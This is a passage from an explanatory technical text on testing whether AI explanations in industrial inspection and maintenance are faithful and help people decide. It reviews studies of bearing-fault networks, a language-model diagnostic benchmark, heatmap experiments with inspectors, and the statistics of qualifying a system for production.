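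Decker and colleagues counted the fault frequency and ten multiples, each with a margin of 2%, because real bearings deviate slightly from the formula. For the pump, the first band runs from 88.2 to 91.8 a second, which excludes the transformer's hum at 100. But the bands get wider at higher multiples, and the last three also contain multiples of the hum, at 800, 900 and 1,000. Together the bands cover about 24% of the range up to 1,010. A network that relied equally on every frequency in that range would have an informative share of 24%, so a share of 30% would be weak evidence and 70% much stronger.

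The calculation has to use the geometry of the bearing actually installed. When the balls press squarely on the rings, the formula uses d / D, the ratio of a ball's diameter to that of the circle the balls run on. If they press at an angle α, it uses (d / D) × cos α instead. An angle of 25 degrees would raise the pump's calculated frequency from 90 to about 92, just outside the 2% margin.

Decker and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on bearings with artificial damage running at one speed. They then tested the networks on bearings with real damage, first at the same speed and then at a speed not used in training. For comparison, they also tested a simple rule that flags a bearing when enough of the energy in its signal's envelope is at the fault frequency and its multiples.

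| Model | Recall, artificial damage | Recall, real damage | Recall, new speed | Precision, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 95.6% | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 99.3% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Fully connected network | 99.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Envelope rule | 81.5% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 65.7% |

Recall on artificial damage did not distinguish the networks, but the informative share did. On faults that the envelope rule could also detect, the convolutional network relied most on the fault frequencies and the fully connected one least. Their recall on real damage followed the same order. This is encouraging but not proof, because with only three networks the orders would match by chance one time in six.

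A high share doesn't guarantee good performance either. The convolutional network missed 42% of the faults at the new speed, while the envelope rule missed only 16%. However, the envelope rule raised many false alarms, and it had an advantage because Decker and colleagues had tuned its threshold separately for each data set.

A low share also needs careful interpretation, because some damaged bearings don't show the classic pattern and the networks relied on other features to detect them. An engineer can treat those features as suspicious, but the fault-frequency check doesn't show whether they are false clues or real signs that engineers don't yet know.

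### A frequency that the model predicts itself

*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that diagnoses a fault and also predicts its frequency. Software then compares this prediction with the frequency calculated for the diagnosed fault from the bearing's geometry and speed. For example, in the pump's bearing, an outer-ring crack would knock 90 times a second and an inner-ring crack 135 times. If the network diagnoses an outer-ring crack but predicts 133 knocks a second, the mismatch shows that something is wrong before anyone opens the pump.

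The predicted frequencies were off by about 6 Hz on average. Chen and colleagues measured how well the gap identifies wrong diagnoses by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis has a larger gap than a randomly chosen correct one. This was 0.970 on one public data set and 0.871 on another. The network's ordinary confidence scored higher on both, at 0.983 and 0.969. The gap still helped to separate correct from wrong diagnoses when confidence was high, which is when a second signal is most useful.

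The gap doesn't show what the diagnosis relied on, because the same network outputs the diagnosis and the frequency separately. A network could have learned to output both "outer ring" and "90" whenever it detected the transformer's hum, and the gap would still be zero.

The recordings are also very short. At 64,000 readings a second, a segment of 1,024 readings lasts 16 milliseconds. Knocks at 90 a second are 11 milliseconds apart, so a segment contains only one or two, too few to measure their rate well. Chen and colleagues stretched and compressed the training recordings to stop the network from memorising one frequency for each fault. On data with several speeds, the network's error was about a third lower than that of the best fixed guess for each fault. That is a real improvement, but knowing the diagnosis alone would have given much of the accuracy. A technician with a portable meter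 has a more independent check because her measurement doesn't come from the network.

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to turn the diagnosis, frequency and other evidence into a report. With detailed instructions alone, 10% to 12% of reports contained unsupported claims. Training the model on 498 examples reduced this to 2%. These figures measure whether the text matches the evidence the model received, not whether that evidence explains the diagnosis.

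### What happened when researchers reversed the conditions

A language model that recommends a repair can also write reasons for it, but its answer may not depend on those reasons. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from IBM and university researchers, provides some evidence on whether it does. The benchmark is based on 118 rules that engineers had written for 16 types of equipment, mainly for heating and cooling buildings. Each rule links conditions, such as a pressure that stays too high for two hours, to possible causes or repairs.

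They turned the rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. The model gets a description of the equipment and the conditions. In most questions it has to choose the most likely cause from four options, and in the others it has to find the option that doesn't fit. They tested 29 language models and then changed the questions in several ways:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Original questions | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6%, GPT-5.4 73.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.7% |
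| Ten options | Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 59.8%, and only five models scored above 50% |
| Different order, labels and prompt wording | No model was right on both versions of more than 51.5% of questions |
| Conditions rewritten as prose | 17 models lost 4.2 points on average |

The scores in the first, second and fourth rows give each type of equipment equal weight. The differences between the top three models mean little, because dozens of questions come from the same rule. De Silva and colleagues estimate that the questions provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones.

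Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions and averaged 45.0%. On 12 of these questions, none of the nine gave the correct answer, although the rules' authors had classed all 12 as entry-level. De Silva and colleagues conclude that the benchmark requires specialist knowledge, but some questions may also be ambiguous. One sample question lists "Belts are loose or broken" and "Broken Belt" as separate options.

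A simple program that chose the option whose wording was closest to the question beat 14 of the 29 models on the ten-option version, so the models might have been matching words instead of reasoning. To test this in the four leading models, De Silva and colleagues used a placeholder to replace words that appeared in the conditions and in exactly one option. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on average, so shared words explain little of those models' success.

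Reversing the conditions had a much larger effect. The researchers changed every "greater than" to "less than" and the other way round, and added the option "None of the above", which should now be correct. Most answers didn't follow the change:

| Model | Kept the original answer | Chose "None of the above" | Chose another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 20.7% | 15.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 50.2% | 15.5% | 34.3% |
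| Mistral Small | 48.8% | 16.6% | 34.6% |

De Silva and colleagues later extended the test to eight models. No model chose "None of the above" more than 24.0% of the time, and five kept the original answer in at least 48% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models recognise familiar rules more than they evaluate the conditions.

This probably overstates the problem somewhat. In one of the original questions, a chiller is off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours, and the answer is that an oil heater may be running. In the reversed version, the chiller draws less than 5 kilowatts, which a small oil heater could still explain. The researchers checked the reversed questions by hand, but the original answer may still be reasonable in some of them. Models may also tend not to choose "None of the above", whatever the question. Adding that option to the unchanged questions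 would show how much of the result this tendency explains.

Even so, engineers at a plant can use the same test on a single recommendation. If a language model's output gives low inlet pressure as the reason to suspect a blocked strainer, they can change the pressure reading in the input to high and run the model again. If the answer stays the same and nothing else in the data supports it, low pressure wasn't the reason.

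### Why experts' approval isn't enough

De Silva and colleagues also asked five experts to rate 27 explanations written by the language model Mistral Large, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings were mostly favourable, with about 85% agreement at a threshold of 8. Kappa between pairs of experts was only 0.22 to 0.28, partly because one expert judged very differently from the rest. De Silva and colleagues call this agreement "moderate", but on the scale they use for the practitioners' answers it would be only "fair".

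The experts rated explanations of the original questions, and Mistral Large wasn't among the eight models that answered the reversed ones. The study therefore doesn't quite show that the experts approved the reasoning of models that ignored the conditions. However, two other models from the same company did answer the reversed questions, and both usually failed.

The ratings couldn't have established faithfulness in any case. An expert reading an explanation can judge whether it fits the equipment, but she can't tell whether the model would have answered differently under different conditions. The oil-heater explanation, which got 10 out of 10, said that a chiller drawing power while switched off suggests an auxiliary component. That inference is sensible engineering whether or not the model used the power reading to choose its answer.

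Experts are much better at finding explanations that don't fit the machine. One explanation attributed a pump's pressure problem to sensors that needed calibration. An expert gave it 2 out of 10, because the rule was designed to find a motor drive that should be changing speed but isn't. A plant needs that kind of review but should record the result as a check of the engineering.

Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability*, measured something even narrower, which was how people rated their system's answers to questions about models that predict whether a robot will place screws correctly. Twenty people with professional AI experience rated the answers for two roles, a developer and a worker. They gave middling to high ratings for helpfulness and understandability in both roles. For the worker's role, their ratings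 of the answers' length fell as the answers became more complex.

The researchers first checked that the answers were factually correct, so the ratings measure only how well the system presented those answers. This order is sensible because a clear presentation makes a false answer more convincing. But the raters were AI professionals imagining what a worker needs, and they are a poor substitute for workers, who may not know the terms or have time to read several paragraphs beside a running machine.

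Hofmann and colleagues showed their process experts a force curve and its type of defect, and asked which phases of the press stroke indicated that defect. They then compared the experts' ratings with the phases highlighted in the display. This was a better question because the experts judged the curve itself, so a persuasive display couldn't influence them. They report that the assessment supported the explanations. This is evidence that the highlighted phases make physical sense, but testing whether the model relies on them requires altering its inputs.

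### What a plant can test without seeing inside the model

Suppliers often keep their models secret, but many of these checks need only a way to submit readings and see the resulting score.

| Check | What it requires | Can the plant run it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the named inputs | Stored readings and the score | Yes |
| Repeat the explanation | Similar recordings and the explanation software | Yes |
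| Compare methods | The score for SHAP or occlusion, the network itself for Grad-CAM | Partly |
| Plant a known fault | An altered recording or a part with a known defect | Yes |
| Plant a false clue in training | The training data and a way to retrain the model | Usually only with the supplier |
| Compare with the fault frequency | Raw vibration, shaft speed, bearing geometry and the score | Yes, with a method such as SHAP |
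| Reverse a condition | A way to edit what the language model receives | Yes |

When a system shows only whether there is an alarm, an engineer can change an input gradually until the alarm clears and note how large the change was. This takes more runs than reading a score, and it misses changes in the score that don't cross the threshold.

If the system accepts only live sensor data, the plant has to change what the sensors measure. It can run a circuit board with a known defect, or mount a cracked bearing on a test rig and slow the shaft from 25 to 20 revolutions a second. The fault frequency should then drop from 90 to 72 Hz, and a faithful explanation of a sound model should show the same change. If the explanation stays at 100 Hz, that suggests the model is responding to the transformer.

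These tests are easier to arrange before the plant buys the system, because the contract can require a test copy that accepts stored recordings, returns the score and identifies the model version. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether last year's test results apply to the model running today.

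## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not help the person who reads it. An inspector may have no time to study it, or may check only what it highlights. Researchers test whether an explanation helps by showing one group only the system's output and another group both the output and the explanation. If they assign people to the groups at random, a large enough difference in errors is probably due to the explanation.

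Experiments on industrial tasks have had mixed results. Heatmaps greatly reduced errors at a Siemens factory. In a laboratory chocolate-inspection task, highlights reduced errors when they marked the right place and increased them when they marked the wrong one. An experiment on maintenance found no significant effect.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of heatmaps on 56 employees of a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. The employees knew the products and were used to quality control. Each had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board, to judge photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had missing, wrong or faulty components.

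Beside each photograph, the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could be wrong, but not how often. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw an anomaly heatmap, which coloured the areas that differed from faultless boards. Both groups saw the same scores. After exclusions, the score-only group had 22 workers and the heatmap group had 26.

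The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives defective and sound boards equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of defective boards rejected + share of sound boards passed)

A worker who passed every board would judge 86% of them correctly but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The last two rows below turn the percentages into boards per worker:

| | System alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
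|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Detection rate | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Defective boards passed, out of 28 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Sound boards rejected, out of 172 | 3 | 8 | 0.7 |

Both improvements from the heatmap are statistically significant. The heatmap didn't slow the workers, who took about five seconds a board in both groups. It may even have saved time, because five of the six workers the researchers excluded for not finishing had only the score. But a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five.

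Including all 56 workers raised the gain in balanced accuracy from 7.7 to 8.1 points. The gain in detection was less robust: under one combination of exclusion rules, it fell from 11.0 to 8.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Siemens helped fund one of the researchers, who declares no competing interest.

### What the workers added to the system

These results have two reasonable readings. Senoner and colleagues emphasise that the heatmap made the workers' contribution useful. Workers who saw only the score did seven points worse than the system alone, so a factory that used them this way would pay inspectors and get worse results. With the heatmap, 19 of the 26 workers did better than the system.

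A manager could reply that the workers with heatmaps added only 0.7 points to what the system achieved alone. On average, they let through as many defective boards as the system did but rejected about two fewer sound boards in every 200. The work took each of them around 16 minutes.

The system was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, with three false alarms and two missed defects. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of its wrong outputs, so they nearly always caught the two defects it had missed. Yet they passed about two defective boards each, so the system had correctly flagged most of the defective boards they passed. A second look at flagged boards that a worker wanted to pass might therefore have caught more defects than either the workers or the system did.

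The result on overruling errors is based on those five images. The 22 workers with only the score made 110 decisions about them and followed the system's mistake in 15. The 26 with heatmaps made 130 decisions and followed it in four. A single image could account for the whole difference if it misled 15 workers in the first group and four in the second, and a different five errors might give a different result.

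Most of the improvement came from cases where the system was right. Workers with only the score overruled about 13 correct outputs each, while those with heatmaps overruled fewer than three. That difference accounts for about 10 of the 10.5 errors per worker that the heatmaps prevented. The experiment is good evidence that heatmaps can stop people from overruling an accurate system, but much weaker evidence that they help people catch its mistakes.

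### More defects than on a real line

In the experiment, 14% of the boards were defective. On the production line in the running example, only 1% are. If the error rates stayed the same there, the results for a day's 10,000 boards would be:

| | Defective boards caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 93 | 173 | 35% |
| Workers with score | 82 | 475 | 15% |
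| Workers with score and heatmap | 93 | about 40 | about 70% |

On these numbers, the workers with heatmaps look much more useful because they save over 130 sound boards a day. But the error rates may change when defects are rarer. An inspector who finds a defect on every hundredth board, rather than every seventh, may stop expecting defects and look less carefully.

Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that the high defect rate may have changed what workers expected, but argue that it probably had little effect on the findings because both groups saw the same images. This reasoning holds for the comparison between the two groups, but not for the comparison with the system alone, because the system gives a board the same score however rare defects are.

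The heatmap gave workers a reason for the score, but it also showed them where to look. On a crowded circuit board, this reduces searching even for someone who never wonders why the score is low. A plain arrow might have worked just as well. Testing this would require a third group that saw an arrow pointing to the reddest part of the heatmap but not the heatmap itself.

### The same comparison with other people

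The factory experiment had no group of workers who inspected the boards without the system. Senoner and colleagues included such a group when they repeated the task online with 430 paid participants who weren't specialists. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% for people working alone, 81.4% for those given the score, and 87.6% for those given both the score and the heatmap. The system alone reached 95.6%.

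They also tested 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The heatmap raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but they detected 90.4% of the lesions with or without it. The three experiments differ most in how often people followed wrong outputs:

| People | Display | Followed correct outputs | Followed wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Score | 93.5% | 13.6% |
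| Factory workers | Score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% |
| Online participants | Score | 92.9% | 34.2% |
| Online participants | Score and heatmap | 95.2% | 20.9% |
| Radiologists | Score | 72.4% | 42.3% |
| Radiologists | Score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% |

The factory workers and online participants became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The radiologists mostly became more willing to follow the system, including when it was wrong. Their accuracy still improved because the system was right about 45 of the 50 images. It was again wrong about only five, so the increase in overreliance could be due to chance.

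The type of heatmap may also have mattered. The factory workers could compare each coloured area with the picture of a faultless board. The radiologists saw a Grad-CAM map, which marks the areas of an image that influenced a classifier, and they had no picture of the same patient when healthy.

### Chocolate bars and misplaced highlights

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated an AI system so that they could choose when and how it made mistakes, which they could not have done with a real one. They ran two experiments at TUD Dresden University of Technology, each with 30 people from the university's volunteer pool.

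Each photograph showed a mould of 81 chocolate bars, with a fault in one bar at most. Participants first read the system's verdict, "chocolate is faulty" or "chocolate is okay", and then had five seconds to make their own decision. Everyone did one block of trials with only the verdict and another in which a red box also marked the supposed fault. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, from obvious air bubbles to faint fractures. The second used only fractures and had more trials.

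The system's verdict was right for 80% of the moulds. But in 10% of all trials, it correctly reported a fault while the box marked an intact bar. The explanation was then wrong even though the verdict was right. Participants made these errors:

| What the system did | Experiment 1, verdict only | Experiment 1, with boxes | Experiment 2, verdict only | Experiment 2, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
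| Reported a fault, box in the right place | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a fault, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Correctly passed the mould | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Raised a false alarm | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. In the second row, the system had correctly reported a fault, so participants who made an error had overruled it. Most of them had probably looked at the box, seen an intact bar and decided the whole mould was fine.

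Eye-tracking data support this account. In the second experiment, a misplaced box cut the time people spent searching the rest of the mould from 2.6 seconds to 1.6. Many participants searched less, though few stopped searching altogether. They looked at the real fault in only 53.6% of trials with a misplaced box, compared with 74.9% without boxes. When the box was in the right place, the share rose from 73.5% to 93.9%.

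Across all trials in the second experiment, the boxes reduced the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and decision time from 3.4 seconds to 2.2. Accepting every verdict from the system would have produced a 20% error rate. As at Siemens, people who saw only the system's output did worse than the system alone, while those who also saw the areas it highlighted did better.

Highlights can therefore be useful even if some are wrong. On moulds that the system correctly classified as faulty, a well-placed box reduced errors by 30.8 points and a misplaced one increased them by 24.8. In the experiment, 18% of the boxes were misplaced. If people kept reacting in the same way, the boxes would reduce errors overall until about 55% were misplaced.

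This average is not very reassuring if the misplaced highlights all involve one kind of defect. For example, a camera system might recognise boards with cracked joints but always highlight the connector beside the crack. Inspectors might then miss more cracks than they would without the heatmap, even if their overall results improved. A plant should check where the highlights fall for each type of defect separately.

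Müller and colleagues link their results to about 30 years of research on visual cues in tasks such as reading X-rays and screening luggage. In that research, the conditions that make a cue most helpful also make it most harmful when it is wrong. People rely more on cues that are usually right, that help with a difficult search or that have a clear outline. In one study, compared with a broken circle, a complete circle on an X-ray made readers better at finding tumours inside it but worse at finding tumours outside it.

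### Borderline faults

In both inspection experiments, every item was either faulty or not. Much real inspection concerns borderline products, such as a bar with a slight mark that some inspectors would pass. An explanation can change how strictly people judge such a bar, but it can't make their judgment right or wrong.

In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller asked participants whether to keep or discard faulty chocolate bars, and how severe each fault was. In half the trials, a heatmap showed which areas had led the system to judge the bar faulty. Müller expected people to discard more chocolate when they saw the heatmap, but found no overall effect.

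The heatmap led people to discard more bars with large, inconspicuous faults and fewer with smaller, conspicuous ones. These opposite shifts are easy to miss in an average. They occurred only when people relied on the heatmap without inspecting the original image.

One possible reason is that a heatmap can make a large, faint mark look vivid while its colours hide a small, sharp one. Whatever the cause, a factory could show inspectors the original photograph first, at full size. It could also give them the same borderline parts with and without heatmaps and compare how many of each type they reject. If the numbers differed, the software would have moved the acceptance limit without anyone in quality control deciding to do so.

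### Experiments on maintenance

In maintenance, the explanation usually consists of sensor names and numbers instead of a coloured picture. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested such explanations on 24 chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto. The students had to decide whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor fault or had failed. The system always gave its own estimate. Depending on the block of trials, it also showed one of four explanations:

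- no explanation
- the weight that each of five sensor readings had in the estimate
- the if-then rules behind the estimate
- both the weights and the rules

Each student judged 48 cases, and the system was wrong in eight of them. In four of those, it had used the wrong sensor readings, and in the other four it had weighted the readings incorrectly. The explanations were thus designed to reveal exactly these mistakes.

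The explanations had no significant effect on the students' accuracy, how often they followed correct estimates or how often they rejected wrong ones. The explanations also didn't significantly change response time, workload, confidence or trust. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues conclude that disclosing a system's reasoning doesn't necessarily improve performance.

But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Each student saw only two wrong estimates with each type of explanation. The odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.43 times as high with the weights as without an explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4. If students rejected half of the wrong estimates without an explanation, that interval would correspond to rejecting between 37% and 77% of them with the weights.

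The students also had little need for the explanations, because the researchers had taught them to work out the right answer themselves. They read five sensor values, compared each with a threshold and averaged the resulting probabilities. Explanations may help more when checking the system's answer is slow or expensive, as when a technician has to choose which of five bearings to open.

Later work from the University of Toronto includes a 2023 experiment by Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson on types of explanation for reliability maintenance. On its page *Human-AI Interaction*, which describes this line of research, the university writes that there is no consensus on which explanations, if any, help users perform better or trust a system appropriately.

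A more recent study was closer to factory conditions but offers weaker evidence. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) asked three experienced press-line operators to deal with four simulated faults based on sensor data from a real hydraulic press. One interface showed only warnings and error codes. The other added probable causes, signs of the system's confidence and recommended repairs. Apak reports that operators had more balanced trust and greater awareness of the situation with the second interface.

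The paper gives no response times, accuracy figures or scores to support this, and Apak describes the work as exploratory. The operators dealt with the same four faults on both interfaces, so what they learned on one could have helped them on the other. The second interface also recommended what to do, so an operator could act faster without understanding the cause any better. A separate table rates workload as "high" with an opaque system and "low" with an explained one, but the comparison is conceptual, so a supplier shouldn't quote it as a measurement.

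### Why reported trust is a poor outcome

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, often with a standard questionnaire. But more trust is better only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Researchers therefore use the term "trust calibration" for matching trust to a system's actual reliability. If a pump monitor is usually wrong at low speeds, an explanation that makes technicians trust it less at those speeds improves calibration, even though their trust ratings may fall.

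A single rating also can't show whether people trust the system in the right cases. Suppose a camera system passes 200 boards, of which 10 are defective, and an inspector then checks them all. Scrapping a sound board costs $50, and shipping a defective one costs $500. A persuasive new display might change her decisions like this:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Sound boards she rejects | 10 | 0 |
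| Defective boards she passes | 3 | 9 |
| Total errors | 13 | 9 |
| Cost of errors | $2,000 | $4,500 |

With the new display, she agrees with the system on 199 boards instead of 183, and would probably say she trusts it more. She also makes fewer errors, but they cost more than twice as much because she now passes nearly every defective board that the system missed.

Real experiments have also found that people's opinions don't always match their performance. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues cite a study in which people who received any explanation performed worst, although they said they understood the system better with more information. In another study, more information helped people calibrate their trust, but they performed worse as the automation became more capable.

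Questions about trust can still help explain a result. If inspectors ignore a heatmap that would have helped them, their answers may show that they distrust it because of an earlier version. But a trial's outcome measure should be the decisions people make, reported separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong.

### A trial that a plant can run

A plant can test its own inspectors on stored photographs without risking that a defective board reaches a customer. It needs to compare four conditions: the system alone, inspectors alone, inspectors with the score, and inspectors with the score and heatmap. The first needs no participants, because an engineer can calculate the system's results from the same photographs. The plant needs both of the first two conditions to tell whether inspectors using the system do better than the system alone and better than they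 do unaided.

Suppose 18 inspectors each check three sets of 600 boards on different days, one unaided, one with the score, and one with both the score and the heatmap. The order of these conditions and the set used for each vary between inspectors, so that practice or an easy set doesn't favour one condition. At five seconds a board, each session lasts 50 minutes. If the plant has enough inspectors, it is safer to use a separate group for each condition, because someone used to heatmaps may search differently without them.

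The defect rate has to be a compromise. On the real line, the system misses only one defective board in every 1,000 boards, so an inspector in a fully realistic session might never see a miss. The plant can raise the defect rate to 3% and add system errors. These should be real errors from its archive, because invented ones may be easier to notice. An X-ray or electrical test should determine which boards are defective, because old labels may repeat the inspectors' mistakes.

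Afterwards, the engineer has to undo the effect of the added errors by applying the inspectors' error rates to a normal day's production. With invented results for inspectors who have heatmaps, the calculation looks like this:

| Board and system output | Boards in a session | Boards in a day | Inspectors' error rate | Errors in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, passed | 570 | 9,700 | 0.2% | 19 |
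| Sound, rejected | 12 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Defective, rejected, heatmap on the defect | 9 | 80 | 4% | 3 |
| Defective, rejected, heatmap elsewhere | 3 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Defective, passed | 6 | 10 | 40% | 4 |

The inspectors would reject 39 good boards a day, compared with 200 for the system alone, and ship 9 defective ones instead of 10. Looking at every board would take about 14 hours of labour. A manager can compare the cost of that labour with the value of keeping 161 more good boards and shipping one fewer defective one. She should repeat the calculation for inspectors who see only the score, to find out how much of the benefit comes from the heatmap.

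The three sets together contain 18 boards that the system missed and 36 false alarms, compared with two misses and three false alarms in the Siemens experiment. That is enough to detect a large difference between displays, but showing that a miss rate is low enough for production takes many more boards. A few inspectors should also do a longer session with a 1% defect rate, to check whether they miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare.

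For every board, the software should record the inspector's decision, the system's output, the time taken, and whether the inspector enlarged the photograph or asked for a measurement. Before the trial starts, the plant should choose its main outcome and write down its rules for excluding inspectors. Inspectors who run out of time should stay in the results, because a display that slows people down would otherwise look better than it is. The analysis should treat the 18 inspectors as the sample, not their thousands of decisions, since one careless person can produce hundreds of errors.

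A trial for maintenance needs a different plan, because leaving a cracked bearing in a working pump is unsafe. The plant can instead collect 40 old cases in which a strip-down established the bearing's condition, including some where the monitor was wrong. Technicians read the data available on the day of the alarm and decide whether to repair, inspect or wait. If they ask for a grease sample or a meter reading, they get the recorded result, and the software counts the request as part of the cost.

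The plant can then try the explanations on live alarms. For each new alarm that isn't urgent, the software randomly shows or withholds an explanation, and the crew records the hours worked, the parts used and what they found. After several months, the plant can use these records to calculate α, the factor it had to assume in its cost estimate, separately for correct and false alarms. A trial this short can't show whether technicians gradually lose the skill to diagnose a pump without the monitor.

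## Qualifying the system for production

Before a machine-learned system replaces or assists an inspection, the plant has to qualify it, which means showing that no more defects will get through than before. Qualification starts with measuring how many defects the inspectors miss, because the plant can't otherwise tell whether the system matches their performance. In some industries, the law also sets conditions on explanations, human review and later changes to the model.

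### What inspectors miss now

Sandia National Laboratories (2014), a US nuclear weapons research centre, reviewed studies of visual inspection from the 1950s onwards and reported that error rates of 20% to 30% are common. Johnson and colleagues took the same range from research published in 1975, so both figures may come from the same early experiments.

Inspectors' error rate depends heavily on the task. Estimates for the simplest accept-or-reject decisions go as low as one error in 1,000. *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater* (Leach and Morris, 1998) reports error rates of 47% for inspection by eye and 24% for inspection with magnetic particles, which gather at cracks in magnetised steel. People who did well also tended to do well in tests of visual search and of finding a figure hidden in a pattern. A plant that measures only its two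 best inspectors will therefore overestimate how accurate the others are.

The plant also has to count misses and false alarms separately, as in the Siemens experiment, because when defects are rare, the overall error rate can be low even if the system misses most of them.

A plant shouldn't assume that someone has already measured its baseline. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) notes that researchers had studied visual inspection since the early 20th century but had not addressed its reliability for nuclear weapons parts.

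A plant can measure its own baseline by mixing parts of known condition into normal production and counting how many defective ones the inspectors catch, separately for each type of defect. Inspectors should know that these parts are in use but not when they will appear, because people look harder when they know they are being tested.

### How many defective samples a test needs

Suppose a system misses a share q of all defective boards. If an engineer tests it on n defective boards chosen at random, the chance that it catches every one is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of q at which this chance is exactly 5%:

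q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 28 defective boards and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10%, because a system with a higher miss rate would catch all 28 less than 5% of the time. To show a miss rate under 1% with the same confidence, the system has to catch 299 out of 299. Dividing 3 by the number of defective samples gives nearly the same limits and is easier to remember.

The system missed two of the 28 defective boards in the Siemens experiment, a miss rate of 7% with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 21%. The sample was large enough to compare two groups of workers, but approving the system for production would require a much larger one.

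A test plan can allow a few misses if it includes more samples:

| Misses allowed | Samples to show under 10% missed | Samples to show under 1% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The upper left figure is the "29 of 29" rule in non-destructive testing, which uses ultrasound, X-rays or similar methods to look for cracks without damaging the part. A method that finds 29 out of 29 flaws of a given size has shown at least 90% detection at 95% confidence. With 28 out of 28, the upper limit on the miss rate would be slightly above 10%. The flaws have to be about the same size because large cracks are easier to find. If 20 of the 29 are 5 millimetres long and nine are 1 millimetre, the result for the small cracks is based on only nine samples, and the method could miss up to 28% of them at the same confidence level.

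Good systems often fail under this rule. One that detects 95% of flaws will find all 29 only 23% of the time, and even one that detects 99% will fail one test in four. A supplier whose system fails will want to try again. But a system that detects exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing each test, and over ten tests with fresh samples its chance of passing at least once is 38%. The plant therefore needs to fix the number of samples and permitted misses in advance, and record every attempt. PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, includes a similar precaution in *Annex 22*, its 2025 draft on AI in medicines manufacturing. Under the draft, a manufacturer has to record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times.

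Collecting the samples is easier in some plants than in others. The circuit-board line produces 299 defective boards in about three days, although someone has to X-ray every board to find them all. Showing a miss rate under 1% separately for cracked joints and for missing components requires 299 boards with each defect. A plant with ten pump failures a year would need about 30 years to collect 299 failures.

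The samples also have to be independent. Ten photographs of each of 30 boards provide at most 30 independent samples, not 300, and fewer if all the boards came from one bad batch of solder paste.

### Test parts that differ from production

The formula accounts for chance in sampling, but not for test parts that don't represent real defects. Real cracks are rare and valuable, so engineers often cut narrow slots into good parts for testing instead. A slot has clean edges and an even width, while the faces of a real crack may touch, so the slot may be much easier to detect. A system that finds all 299 slots in a test can therefore still miss half the real cracks.

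Learned systems are particularly vulnerable to this because they can rely on any feature that distinguishes the test parts. Decker and colleagues tested three bearing networks. All three would have qualified on artificial damage, but each missed more than 40% of the real damage at a new speed.

Annex 22 addresses this by requiring the plant to describe what the system will encounter before testing it. A process expert is responsible for the description, which must cover common and rare variations in the input and divide them into subgroups such as defect type, material, equipment or site. The test data must include enough samples from every subgroup. PIC/S also requires the plant to keep test data away from the people who train the model. Someone who has seen the test data may work on the training only together with a colleague who has not.

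In the European nuclear industry, the network ENIQ recommends combining trials on test pieces with a technical justification, a written argument from physics, modelling and earlier results that an inspection will work on the real component. Trials alone are not enough, because no plant can collect 299 cracked reactor nozzles. The justification has to explain, for example, why a result on a flat steel plate should hold on a curved weld. This is harder to explain for a learned system, because engineers can calculate how ultrasound travels around a curve but not how the system will respond to the changed echo.

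### Attribute agreement in the car industry

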